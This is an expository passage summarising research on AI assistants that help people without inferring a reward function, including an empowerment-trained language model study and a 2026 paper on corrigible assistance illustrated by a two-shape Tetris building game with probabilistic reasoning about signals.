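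An assistant can be helpful without having learned what a person wants. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to assist people without inferring a reward function. They trained it to increase a person's ability to bring about whatever changes they want, and to leave important decisions to them. In a study with 18 people, 14 preferred it to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 31% more often.

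Unlike the algorithms from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, AssistanceZero works with people who behave as they like, but it has no guarantee. Its training also treats how the person plays as fixed, although people may build differently once they realise an assistant is learning from them.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies games in which this matters. In its main example, a person and a robot take turns building one of two Tetris shapes, and only the person knows which. The robot should interpret the first block by considering what the person would have done if they had wanted the other shape. Suppose people who want an L start in the corner 80% of the time, and people who want a T do so 20% of the time. If both shapes are equally likely beforehand, a block in the corner means there is an 80% chance that the person wants the L. If people instead use the corner as a deliberate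 signal for the L, the same block means they certainly want the L. A robot that expects such signals from someone who is just building naturally will be certain of the wrong shape one time in five.
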